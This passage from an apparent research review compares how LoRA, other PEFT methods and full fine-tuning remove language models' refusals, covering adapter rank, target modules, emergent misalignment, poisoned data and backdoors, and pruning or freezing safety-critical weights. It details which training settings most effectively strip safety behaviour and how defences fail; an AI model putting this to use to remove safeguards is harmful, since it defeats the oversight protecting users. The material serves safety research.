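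The scores also depend on the judge. The figures above come from GPT-4o mini applying the StrongREJECT scoring guide. When a smaller model trained for scoring was the judge, Llama 3 8B Instruct's average over all the malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, using only LoRA. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. These runs used 64 harmful examples and 30 trials, so they are not strictly comparable with the runs on the smaller models. The smaller dataset is unlikely to have raised the larger models' scores, since in a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B the best LoRA score rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70 when the dataset grew from 64 to 3,000 examples. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise found that larger size did not protect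 models from adapters. A full fine-tuning run at 70 billion parameters is still missing.

### Damage to other abilities

An attacker may care more about keeping the model working than about gaining a point or two of compliance. LoRA might do better at this because it can change each matrix in only a few directions. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *TokenBuncher* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same harmful questions, both in full and with rank-16 adapters on every linear layer. They tried supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers and reinforcement learning with a reward model that favoured harmful answers.

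The table shows what share of answers to the 313 StrongREJECT requests a classifier judged unsafe, followed by accuracy on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The comparison depends on the learning rate, which the table gives as a multiple of the middle rate.

| Training | Learning rate | Unsafe answers | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% |
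| Supervised, full | 0.1 | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% |
| Supervised, full | 1 | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% |
| Supervised, full | 5 | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 1 | 63.6% | 49.6% | 65.2% |
| Supervised, LoRA | 10 | 66.5% | 35.0% | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, full | 0.1 | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA | 1 | 77.6% | 87.8% | 73.2% |

At the middle learning rate, the LoRA model gave six fewer unsafe answers than the fully fine-tuned model and kept noticeably more of its mathematical ability. Feng and colleagues describe this as LoRA learning less and forgetting less. The gap was also small on the 400 HarmBench requests they tested, at 38.3% for full fine-tuning and 36.5% for LoRA.

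The rest of the table makes the advantage look fragile. At a learning rate ten times higher, LoRA was about as harmful as full fine-tuning but scored 37.8% on MATH, lower than any of the full fine-tuning runs. The GSM8K scores are erratic too. Full fine-tuning scored 33.2% at one learning rate and 49.4% at a rate five times higher, so the 16-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning at the middle rate is no larger than the gap between two full fine-tuning runs. Equal learning rates also don't produce equal changes to the weights, so LoRA may have changed them less.

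Reinforcement learning removes most of the trade-off for both methods. The two methods produced almost the same number of unsafe answers and left mathematics scores close to where they started. The one clear difference was on WMDP-evil, a test that Feng and colleagues built by rewording multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge as openly malicious requests. The model answered 15.0% correctly before training, 55.0% after LoRA training and 65.3% after full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is still the stronger method for reinforcement learning. The ten-point gap is larger than any difference between the two methods in willingness to answer, and it reflects competence on harmful requests, which refusal rates do not measure. However, it comes from one model and from runs with different learning rates.

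### Differences between individual models

An average over many models can hide cases where one method works and the other fails. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in a related setting. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that had been trained to unlearn biology with possible dangerous uses. Unlearning is meant to suppress knowledge of a subject, not just the willingness to discuss it. They tried to restore the knowledge with eleven attacks, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, and measured the change in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

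LoRA and full fine-tuning did not work equally well on the same models. The better of the two did at least as well as the best of five prompt-only attacks on 64 of the 65 models. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a further prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute kept secret from the people building the defences. An evaluator who tried only one fine-tuning method could therefore underestimate how vulnerable a given model is, even if the two methods look equal on average.

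Che and colleagues also analysed which attacks tended to succeed on the same models. The main pattern separated LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data from all the other attacks. LoRA on benign text grouped with prompt attacks that don't use the model's gradients. In this experiment, the similarity between fine-tuning attacks seems to have depended more on the training data than on the form of the update.

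These results are mostly about recovering suppressed knowledge, which may be harder or easier than removing a refusal. Che and colleagues did repeat the experiment on nine other versions of the same model, eight of which had extra training to refuse, and fine-tuning attacks again tended to do better than prompt attacks. Nine models are too few to say much about which form of fine-tuning suits which model.

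### Four PEFT methods on benign data

Most people who fine-tune models do not want to remove their refusals, so benign data raises a different issue. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (November 2025), Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues studied the effects of PEFT in that situation. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Gemma) on two cleaned collections of ordinary conversations. They used four methods: LoRA at rank 4, IA3, prompt tuning, and P-tuning, a more elaborate form of prompt tuning. They tested the resulting 264 models on the same 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had used, and judged the responses with the classifier Llama Guard 2.

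Across all the models, the share of safe answers fell by 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA3 mostly preserved safety or improved it slightly, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. P-tuning reduced it in all 11 categories of harm. The changes also varied much more under P-tuning, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points, compared with 3.1 for IA3.

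The number of trainable parameters cannot explain this pattern. In a model with a width of 4,096, a prompt of 20 trained vectors has 81,920 trainable parameters, while a rank-4 adapter on two square matrices in each of 32 layers has about 2.1 million. Yet training a prompt did more damage. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapters leave most of what safety training did in place, while a trained prompt changes the input directly and may bypass the safeguards. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, since models learn to refuse in conversations with a particular format, and a trained prompt puts unfamiliar vectors in front of that format.

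The starting model also made a large difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave safe answers to 94% of the requests, Gemma to 92% and Mistral to 55%. Afterwards, Llama 3 hardly changed, Mistral's results swung up or down depending on the method, and only Gemma had a significant average decline. A second experiment, with 96 models trained on programming exercises, did find a significant overall drop in safety, and adapters again reduced safety less than trained prompts. Changing the rank and other settings altered the size of the effects but not the order of the methods.

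Taraghi and colleagues excluded 29 of their original 264 models from the analysis. Ten produced invalid outputs, and 19 had lost so much conversational ability that the researchers considered them unusable. Excluding them is reasonable for studying models that people would deploy, but it may also remove some of the worst losses of safety.

The mild effect of LoRA here is hard to reconcile with the Alpaca result, in which LoRA raised the share of Llama 2's answers with the worst score from almost zero to 25%, but the studies differ in several ways. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca before training, which took away most reminders to refuse. They also used an older model and a judge that scored answers on a different scale. Taraghi and colleagues cite the earlier work as evidence that some PEFT methods may disrupt safety more than full fine-tuning does. The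 batch-size experiment is evidence against that interpretation, and Taraghi and colleagues cannot test it in their own study because they did no full fine-tuning themselves.

### Whether restriction matters more for benign data

The form of the update should arguably matter more when the training data is harmless. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the loss by making the model comply, so any method flexible enough to produce compliance will tend to do so. In benign fine-tuning, refusals weaken as a side effect of whatever changes help with the task. A full update, a low-rank update and a trained prompt can learn the same task through different changes, so their side effects will probably differ.

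The part of this argument about harmfulness holds up for LoRA and full fine-tuning. The gaps between the two methods were under one point on the 100 harmful examples, about two points in the matched supervised runs on Qwen, and 0.01 on the StrongREJECT scale over 21 models. Kim and colleagues found a four-point gap in LoRA's favour on their smallest model. One exception is an October 2025 study of attacks that work through overfitting, in which LoRA was weaker than full fine-tuning.

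But the argument assumes that the method is flexible enough, and not every PEFT method is. Among the four methods that Qi and colleagues compared, the more restrictive ones gave the model some protection against deliberate attacks but none against benign fine-tuning. Harmfulness rates ranged from 42% to 81% on the harmful examples and from 0% to 72% on the identity-shifting data. On Alpaca, a benign dataset, the rates for all four methods were between 24% and 26% once full fine-tuning used the same batch size as the PEFT methods.

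Prefix tuning was the weakest attack when the data was harmful, but two closely related trained-prompt methods, prompt tuning and P-tuning, did the most damage in the benign study. A method can be bad at learning to comply from harmful data and still disturb the model enough to make it refuse less. If that is right, restricting fine-tuning more does not consistently make it safer, and the number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to the risk.

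Whether LoRA is safer than full fine-tuning on benign data is still open. The Alpaca experiment gives 25.2% for LoRA and between 15.8% and 46.4% for full fine-tuning, depending on settings. Hossain and colleagues ran both methods on 1,350 benign passages from books. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two methods averaged 0.35, against 0.85 for the malicious attacks, so benign training did much less damage. However, they chose the most harmful of the 40 trials for the benign runs as well, so the result is a worst case that a user might reach by accident and is little guide to what a typical user would get. A fairer test would tune each method to do well on the benign task, as an ordinary user would, and then count the refusals.

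## How adapter rank affects the loss of refusals

An adapter's rank limits how many directions it can change in each weight matrix, so higher ranks might remove more refusals. Testing this would mean fine-tuning one language model on one harmful dataset at many ranks, from 1 up to full fine-tuning, and counting refusals after each run. Published tests of this kind are hard to find. The closest is a comparison of ranks 32 and 128 in the appendix of a paper on defences, and the appendices of similar papers may contain others. Four sweeps cover related outcomes: ranks 4 to 16 on image models, 4 to 32 and 4 to 512 on poisoned training data, and 1 to 64 on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data.

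### Ranks 32 and 128 on harmful data

The direct comparison is in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which reports attacks on four versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version had ordinary safety training, and the other three had training meant to survive later fine-tuning (Vaccine, Booster or PATCHER). Each attack fine-tuned the model on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics problems. The figures below are attack success rates, judged by another model and averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The full fine-tuning figures come from the paper's other experiments and are averaged in the same way.

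| Safety training | Rank 32, lower learning rate | Rank 128, lower rate | Full, lower rate | Rank 32, rate 5 times higher | Rank 128, higher rate | Full, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3% | 8.9% | 51.1% | 67.5% | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| Vaccine | 16.5% | 51.0% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 80.9% | 68.3% |
| Booster | 0.4% | 12.0% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| PATCHER | 0.7% | 10.3% | 20.9% | 61.0% | 63.3% | 64.4% |

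The attack success rate was higher at rank 128 than at rank 32 in all eight comparisons, so rank probably has some effect. In most comparisons, this effect was much smaller than that of the learning rate. For the model with ordinary safety training, the higher rank added 8 points at the lower learning rate and 6 at the higher one, while the higher learning rate added about 65 points at either rank. Rank had its largest effect on the Vaccine model at the lower learning rate, where the higher rank added more than 34 points.

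Raising the learning rate shrinks the gap between rank 32 and full fine-tuning from 50 points to 12, most likely because the rank-32 adapter had barely moved from its starting point when training at the lower rate ended. Someone who tried only the lower rate would have concluded that a rank-32 adapter can't remove this model's refusals and that full fine-tuning is far more dangerous.

Differences of two or three points mean little here, because the judge was imprecise. When a student labelled 650 responses by hand, between 74% and 81% of those the judge had called harmful were harmful. The comparison also gives no information about ranks below 32, which are the most relevant to how small an update is enough to remove refusals.

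### Benign fine-tuning of image models

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) ran a wider sweep on image generators in *SPQR*. They took versions of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified to stop producing unsafe images, and fine-tuned them on ordinary captioned photographs. The models usually became less safe as the adapter's rank rose. The scores below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a higher score means that safety survived the fine-tuning better.

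| Method used to make the model safe | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.159 |
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 | 0.684 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 | 0.684 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 | 0.942 |

The score fell with each increase in rank for all four methods, and the same happened on two newer versions of Stable Diffusion. The pattern is consistent, but the scale exaggerates its size. The score is 1 / (1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the change in the model's harmfulness on a scale of 0 to 100, so a score of 0.5 means no change. Taken literally, the formula implies that harmfulness in the AdvUnlearn model rose by 1.4 points at rank 4 and 2.7 points at rank 16. In the UCE model it fell by 2.5 points at rank 4 and 0.7 points at rank 16. Going from rank 4 to rank 16 therefore raised harmfulness by one or two points out of 100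 for every method.

Alam and colleagues suggest that a low-rank adapter can disturb only a small part of the model, and that a higher-rank one can disturb more. If that were the whole explanation, full fine-tuning should do the most damage, but for three of the four methods, a rank-16 adapter left the model less safe than full fine-tuning did. This happened even though full fine-tuning ran for 10 to 20 passes over the data and LoRA for at most three.

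It is also unclear how far these results apply to language models. The makers of the image models had suppressed particular kinds of content, which is closer to unlearning, and had not trained the models to refuse requests.

### Poisoned training data

Two studies varied the rank while fine-tuning on data that an attacker had tampered with. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the data taught a programming model to write vulnerable code, and the model wrote more of it as the rank increased from 4 to 32. The paper attributes this to higher ranks coming closer to full fine-tuning.

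*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) covers two kinds of attack at ranks from 4 to 512. Untargeted poisoning, which corrupts training examples to make the model worse in general, did much more damage when the rank was below a threshold. As the rank rose, models became more vulnerable to backdoors, which teach a model to misbehave when the input contains a hidden trigger. Performance on clean data was stable at every rank, so tests on clean data would not have revealed either effect.

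A backdoor is the closer analogue of harmful fine-tuning, since in both cases the attacker wants the model to learn a particular behaviour. If the analogy holds, higher ranks should remove refusals somewhat more effectively, which agrees with the comparison of ranks 32 and 128. But an attack on refusals uses data that openly teaches compliance, and a model may need much less capacity to learn compliance than to learn a hidden trigger.

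### What changes along with rank

Rank is difficult to isolate because the size of the update depends on it too. An adapter's change to a weight matrix is a sum of r terms, each the product of one column of B and one row of A:

ΔW = (α/r) · (b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ)

Raising the rank r adds terms to the sum, and researchers must then choose how to set the multiplier in front of it. They commonly keep α constant, raise α in proportion to r, or use rank-stabilised LoRA, which divides α by the square root of r. The table shows the multiplier under each convention.

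| Convention | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α fixed at 16, multiplier α/r | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| α = 2r, multiplier α/r | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| α fixed at 16, multiplier α/√r | 16 | 5.7 | 2 |

With α fixed, each term has less weight as the rank rises. With α = 2r, each term keeps the same weight, so the total change can grow with the number of terms. No convention holds constant both the weight of each term and the size of the total change. *SPQR* used rank 8 with α = 16 by default. If Alam and colleagues left α at 16 for the other ranks, the multiplier α/r fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose from 4 to 16. If they raised α in proportion to the rank, the multiplier stayed at 2, and the extra damage at rank 16 would be much easier to explain by the size of the update.

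*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 Alpaca examples at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32. To make rank the only variable, it set α = 2r and used the same learning rate and three passes over the data at every rank. The number of trainable parameters still rose from 4.5 million at rank 4 to 35.8 million at rank 32. The final training loss fell from 1.13 to 0.99, so the higher-rank adapters had learned the data better by the time training stopped. If the data had been harmful, models with higher-rank adapters would probably have complied with more harmful requests, but a rank-4 adapter might have caught up if trained for longer.

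When every run in a rank sweep has the same number of steps, the sweep partly measures how quickly each adapter learns rather than what it could eventually learn. Changing α acts much like changing the learning rate, so a sweep with one learning rate for all ranks will also favour the ranks that rate suits.

The size of an adapter's update affects refusals even when its rank stays the same. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports that refusals by Gemma 4 31B fell smoothly as an adapter's contribution increased from zero to full strength. Researchers may therefore mistake an effect of size for an effect of rank if the higher-rank adapters in a sweep also make larger changes. If α is fixed and the learning rate is low, the high-rank adapters may instead be undertrained, making higher rank appear to preserve refusals.

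To avoid this, researchers could search for the best learning rate and number of steps separately at each rank and then compare the best results. Hossain and colleagues came close to this design, but they varied the rank together with the other settings and kept only the best trial, so their scores don't show what each rank could achieve.

### Emergent misalignment and rank in Qwen2.5

The widest sweep, from rank 1 to full fine-tuning, measured emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, collected 800 responses at each rank, and had another model judge which were both coherent and misaligned.

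| Adapter rank | Misaligned, share of all responses | Misaligned, share of coherent prose responses | Coherent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

Full fine-tuning on the same data gave 0.3% in the main experiment, so rank had the opposite effect to the one in the harmful fine-tuning comparison. The prose column is there because a model trained on code sometimes answers ordinary questions with code, which can't easily count as misaligned. Misalignment fell about fivefold in that column too, so the shift towards code doesn't explain the result.

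Drake and Eberstadt explain the effect of rank by how hard it is for a small adapter to learn the task. They measured a "persona direction" in the model's activations that separates misaligned responses from aligned ones. The model has this direction before safety training. Shifting activations along it makes insecure code slightly more likely, so an adapter with little capacity can reduce its training loss this way, which also causes broad misalignment. An adapter with more capacity can learn to write insecure code without changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

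Drake and Eberstadt's measurements of the activations fit this account. The cosine similarity between the persona direction and the overall shift in activations was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.11 at rank 32 and 0.05 at rank 64. After full fine-tuning it was −0.10, meaning the activations had shifted away from the persona direction. The similarity was negative in four separate training runs. They conclude that full fine-tuning is not simply LoRA with a very high rank, and *SPQR*'s results on image models also suggest this.

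The exact shape of the trend is unreliable because each rank in the sweep had only one training run. At rank 32, the misalignment rate was 5.1% in the sweep but 3.4% in the main experiment, which combined several runs. The difference between rank 1 and rank 64 (about 83 responses out of 800 against about 10) is too large to be sampling noise, but the ranks in between could easily change order with another run.

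The scaling factor may also have contributed. Drake and Eberstadt used rank-stabilised LoRA, with α = 64 in their main experiments. If they kept that value throughout the sweep, the multiplier was 64 at rank 1 and only 8 at rank 64. The rank-1 model also gave more incoherent responses, as one would expect after a cruder or stronger update. To test whether the size of the update explains why full fine-tuning produced no misalignment, they added a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values. Misalignment stayed near zero and the model became worse at writing insecure code, so size does not seem to be the reason. This test used full fine-tuning, so size could still matter among the adapters.

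Model size mattered more than rank. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. Drake and Eberstadt describe the effect as switching on between 14 and 32 billion parameters, but they warn that testing only a few model sizes and using a yes-or-no measure can make a gradual change look sudden.

The training data also changed the result. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced misaligned responses about 22% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter model and about 24% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. Bad medical advice is openly harmful, unlike insecure code, whose harm is hidden in the details. Drake and Eberstadt did not train adapters on the medical data, so there is no rank sweep for openly harmful data, which most resembles the data used in harmful fine-tuning.

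### Rank-1 emergent misalignment

Turner and colleagues (2025) built what they called a model organism of emergent misalignment, a small, controlled case for studying the effect. A single rank-1 adapter made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model broadly misaligned. They reported a sudden transition during training, when the adapter's direction rotated sharply. Rao, Gong and colleagues rebuilt this setup in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) and compared it with a much larger adapter.

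| Setting | Small adapter | Large adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 32 |
| α | 256 | 64 |
| Multiplier, by the usual formula α/r | 256 | 2 |
| Learning rate | twice as high | – |
| Target modules | one | all |

Both adapters made the model misaligned after training on risky financial advice, so rank 1 can be enough. The comparison can't isolate the effect of rank, because four other things changed with it. The very large α is probably essential, because an adapter with a single direction in a single matrix needs a large multiplier to have much influence on a model of this size.

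The study mainly aimed to train the model alternately on bad and good advice. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice then had little effect. Rao and colleagues found that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model a second time. The rank-1 adapter rotated sharply during the first round of training but not in later rounds, so the rotation did not reliably accompany misalignment.

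These results seem to conflict with the rank sweep on Qwen2.5, in which the 14-billion-parameter model hardly became misaligned at rank 1, but the studies used different data and probably different scaling. The financial advice was openly bad, and Rao and colleagues chose it because it had produced the strongest effect in the earlier work. Whether a rank-1 adapter causes emergent misalignment therefore depends heavily on the data.

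### Why emergent misalignment is not the loss of refusals

Researchers test refusal with harmful requests, but they measure emergent misalignment by asking harmless questions and counting how many answers are harmful. A model could therefore do badly on one test and well on the other.

Rao and colleagues ran their misaligned models on StrongREJECT and found no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that emergent misalignment mostly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves responses to harmful ones largely unchanged. They report this as a side result and give no figures, but it is the only direct comparison of emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals among the rank studies.

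Drake and Eberstadt found a similar separation inside the model. They defined a second direction as the difference between the activations of the safety-trained model and those of its base model. All of their fine-tuned models moved back towards the base model by about the same amount (cosine similarities between −0.75 and −0.80), whether they were trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and on secure or insecure code. Only the adapters that had learned from insecure code moved along the persona direction, which was almost at right angles to the second direction.

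Of the two directions, movement towards the base model is arguably more relevant to refusals, because the base model never learned to refuse. If so, the rank sweep measured the wrong thing for studying refusals, and higher ranks could reduce emergent misalignment without protecting refusals. But movement towards the base model is measured only in activations, and a model could move a long way in that direction without refusing fewer requests.

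In the one direct comparison on harmful compliance, raising the rank made the attack slightly more effective. The Qwen2.5 sweep could therefore be misleading, because its results suggest that raising the rank makes fine-tuning on insecure code safer.

### When rank limits learning

Rank should matter when the training data contains more than the adapter can store. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) cites *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) for the finding that rank-1 adapters can come close to higher-rank ones if the scaling factor is large enough. Its own experiment goes further, comparing a rank-1 adapter on only one matrix in one layer with rank-32 adapters on every module in every layer.

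| Trained behaviour | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Risky economic decisions | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Word game, first version | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Word game, second version | 0.56 | 0.68 |

(The scores are for held-out tests of each behaviour. In the word game, the model tries to make the other player say a particular word.)

The rank-1 adapter did as well as the larger one on the first two behaviours but worse on the word games, which the paper attributes to their greater complexity. The comparison slightly favours rank 1, since the scores come from the best layer for each behaviour. The pattern still makes sense, because steering a conversation towards a secret word takes several skills at once, while always choosing the risky option is a simple habit.

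Results on ordinary tasks are similarly mixed. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) varied the rank on question-answering tasks and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning and sometimes beat it, particularly on reasoning tasks and at certain ranks. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work in which models trained with low-rank adapters learned less on code and mathematics than fully fine-tuned models but kept more of their existing abilities.

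Removing refusals looks more like the simple habit than the word game. The model already has the knowledge and ability to answer, so fine-tuning mainly teaches it to start answering. Qi and colleagues removed most refusals with LoRA using only 100 harmful examples, and even rank-1 adapters on 64 matrices of a 7-billion-parameter model have more than 5,000 trainable parameters per example. An adapter of that size is unlikely to run out of capacity, although the optimiser may still have trouble finding a good solution at rank 1.

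Rank could matter more for the quality of the answers, because becoming better at a harmful task is more complicated to learn than becoming willing to attempt it. In reinforcement learning runs by Feng and colleagues, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on willingness to answer but not on correct answers. They did not vary the rank, so it is unclear whether a larger adapter would have closed the gap.

### What a sufficient rank proves

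If a rank-r adapter removes nearly all of a model's refusals, then no matrix needed a change of rank higher than r, for that model, data and set of test requests. A defence that limits attackers to rank-r updates would therefore not stop them. A lower rank might also be enough to remove the refusals.

The bound constrains the model as a whole much less. With rank 1 on 64 matrices, the attacker still has more than half a million numbers to adjust. A higher rank can also make up for adapting fewer matrices. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes an adapter that protects Llama 3 8B against jailbreaks. At rank 32, attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time when the adapter covered every layer and 12% to 44% of the time when it covered only some. Raising the rank of an adapter on a band of middle layers restored the protection once its total capacity matched that of the every-layer adapter. If removing refusals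 works the same way, the smallest sufficient rank depends on how many matrices the attacker adapts, and a statement such as "rank 8 is enough" is incomplete without that number.

The bound also does not show how safety training changed the model. Safety training might change many matrices in complicated ways, and an adapter could override it with a simple change that pushes the model towards answering, without reversing any of the original changes. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-1 adapters are also enough to add refusals, but this too only shows what an adapter can do, and other methods of safety training may work differently.

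Rank-1 adapters can teach a model to write insecure code or take economic risks, and rank made no difference in the ordinary instruction tuning by Dettmers and colleagues. If most behaviours are easy to change at low rank, then removing refusals at low rank isn't evidence that safety is unusually simple or fragile. To show that refusals are special, researchers would need to find the smallest rank that removes them and the smallest rank that teaches each of several other behaviours, using the same model and target modules and choosing the best learning rate for each.

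A failed attack at a given rank proves even less than a successful one. The rank-32 attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B failed at one learning rate and mostly succeeded at another, so a claim that some rank is too low is weak unless other training settings were searched thoroughly.

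## Which layers and weight matrices matter

Training an adapter involves choosing its rank and which weight matrices it will change. Both choices affect the number of trainable parameters, and the choice of matrices could also determine whether the adapter changes the parts of the model that produce refusals. Researchers have tried to find those parts by inspecting safety-trained models, and several have then frozen the parts they found to test whether fine-tuning could still remove the refusals.

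### Target modules and parameter counts

People commonly attach adapters to seven matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Four are in the attention block. The query and key matrices control which tokens each token draws information from, the value matrix controls what information it takes, and the output matrix writes the result back. The other three form the MLP, which expands each token's vector from 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and then compresses it back to 4,096. The MLP matrices are bigger, so their adapters have more parameters at the same rank.

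| Target modules, rank 16 | Trainable parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| All seven matrices, all 32 layers | 41.9 million | 0.52% |
| MLP matrices, all 32 layers | 28.3 million | 0.35% |
| Attention matrices, all 32 layers | 13.6 million | 0.17% |
| Attention matrices, four layers | 1.7 million | 0.02% |
| Attention matrices, one layer | 0.4 million | 0.005% |

The target modules also limit what an adapter can change directly. An attention-only adapter leaves the MLP matrices unchanged, so the MLPs' outputs change only when their inputs do. For a given text, an adapter on layers 20 to 31 (numbering from 0) has no effect on what layers 0 to 19 compute. If those earlier layers detect a harmful request, the adapter can't prevent that, but it can change how the model responds.

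In ordinary training, the choice of matrices clearly matters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared attention-only adapters at rank 256 with MLP-only adapters at rank 128, which gave each about 250 million parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. The attention-only adapters fit the training data noticeably less well, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. The same pattern held for a mixture-of-experts model and for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

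Removing refusals seems to be less demanding. Kim and colleagues removed most refusals from mixture-of-experts models with attention-only adapters. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful examples. With adapters on the four attention matrices, the model refused none of the harmful test requests. Adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices, trained for longer, gave the same result. Because the attention adapters already eliminated refusals, the comparison can't show whether MLP matrices would be the better target on a tighter budget. It is hard to find a study that compares how attention and MLP adapters with equal parameter counts affect refusals.

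### Finding safety-critical weights by deleting them

Wei, Huang and colleagues made an early attempt to locate safety in the weights in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2-Chat for the smallest part that could be removed to stop the model refusing without harming its other abilities.

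The difficulty is that refusing a request also takes general ability, since the model has to understand the request and write a coherent reply. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues used one set of harmful requests with the model's own refusals and another of ordinary instructions with answers. They estimated how much the loss on each set would change if they set a given weight to zero. They then took the weights that mattered most for refusals and excluded those that also ranked highly for ordinary instructions. (The paper calls these weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a matrix.)

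They applied the same idea to ranks. For each matrix, they found the output directions that mattered most for refusals and those that mattered most for ordinary answers. They then removed only the part of the refusal directions that was orthogonal to the ordinary-answer directions.

Deleting less than 3% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised the attack success rate from zero to nearly 100%. Average accuracy on six ordinary reasoning and question-answering tasks was 58% before the deletion and stayed above 50% after it. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks in each matrix, or about 2.5%, also raised the attack success rate. One such edit left accuracy at 58% and gave an attack success rate of 71% on plain harmful requests and above 90% with adversarial prompts or altered sampling settings. Results for the larger model were similar.

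When Wei and colleagues skipped the separation step and removed only the most safety-related rank, accuracy fell from 58% to 38%, so the direction that matters most for refusing also matters for producing language in general. The figures of 3% and 2.5% therefore cover only what is left after setting aside the shared part, and refusals depend on the shared part as well.

Three percent of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model is 210 million, about fifty times the 4.2 million parameters of a rank-8 adapter on two matrices per layer. Training can manage with far fewer parameters than deletion, probably because it can give them any value, not just zero. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety so easily because these regions are sparse. However, they compared safety only with general ability, so it is unclear whether other specific behaviours depend on similarly small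 regions.

Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability overlapped less in MLP matrices than in attention matrices. They took the top 5% of weights for safety and the top 5% for general ability, then divided the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. A similar measure on the top 100 ranks gave the same pattern. This suggests that an MLP-only adapter might remove refusals with less damage to other abilities, but Wei and colleagues did not train such adapters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals with adapters on MLP matrices alone.

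Attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, can hold information about harm without being necessary for refusal. For more than half of the 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads, a simple classifier could use the head's activations to tell harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the heads with the highest classifier accuracy removed refusals less effectively than deleting the weights selected by the separation method. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) likewise found that removing the heads it had identified as safety-critical did not substantially reduce refusals in any model it tested.

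### Freezing the weights that inspection found

If fine-tuning removes refusals by altering safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on benign examples from Alpaca while freezing a growing share of its weights, starting with those most important for safety. The table gives the attack success rate.

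| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped only when training was very short. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the model lowered the attack success rate by five points. The frozen portion was more than twenty times the size of the region whose deletion had removed refusals.

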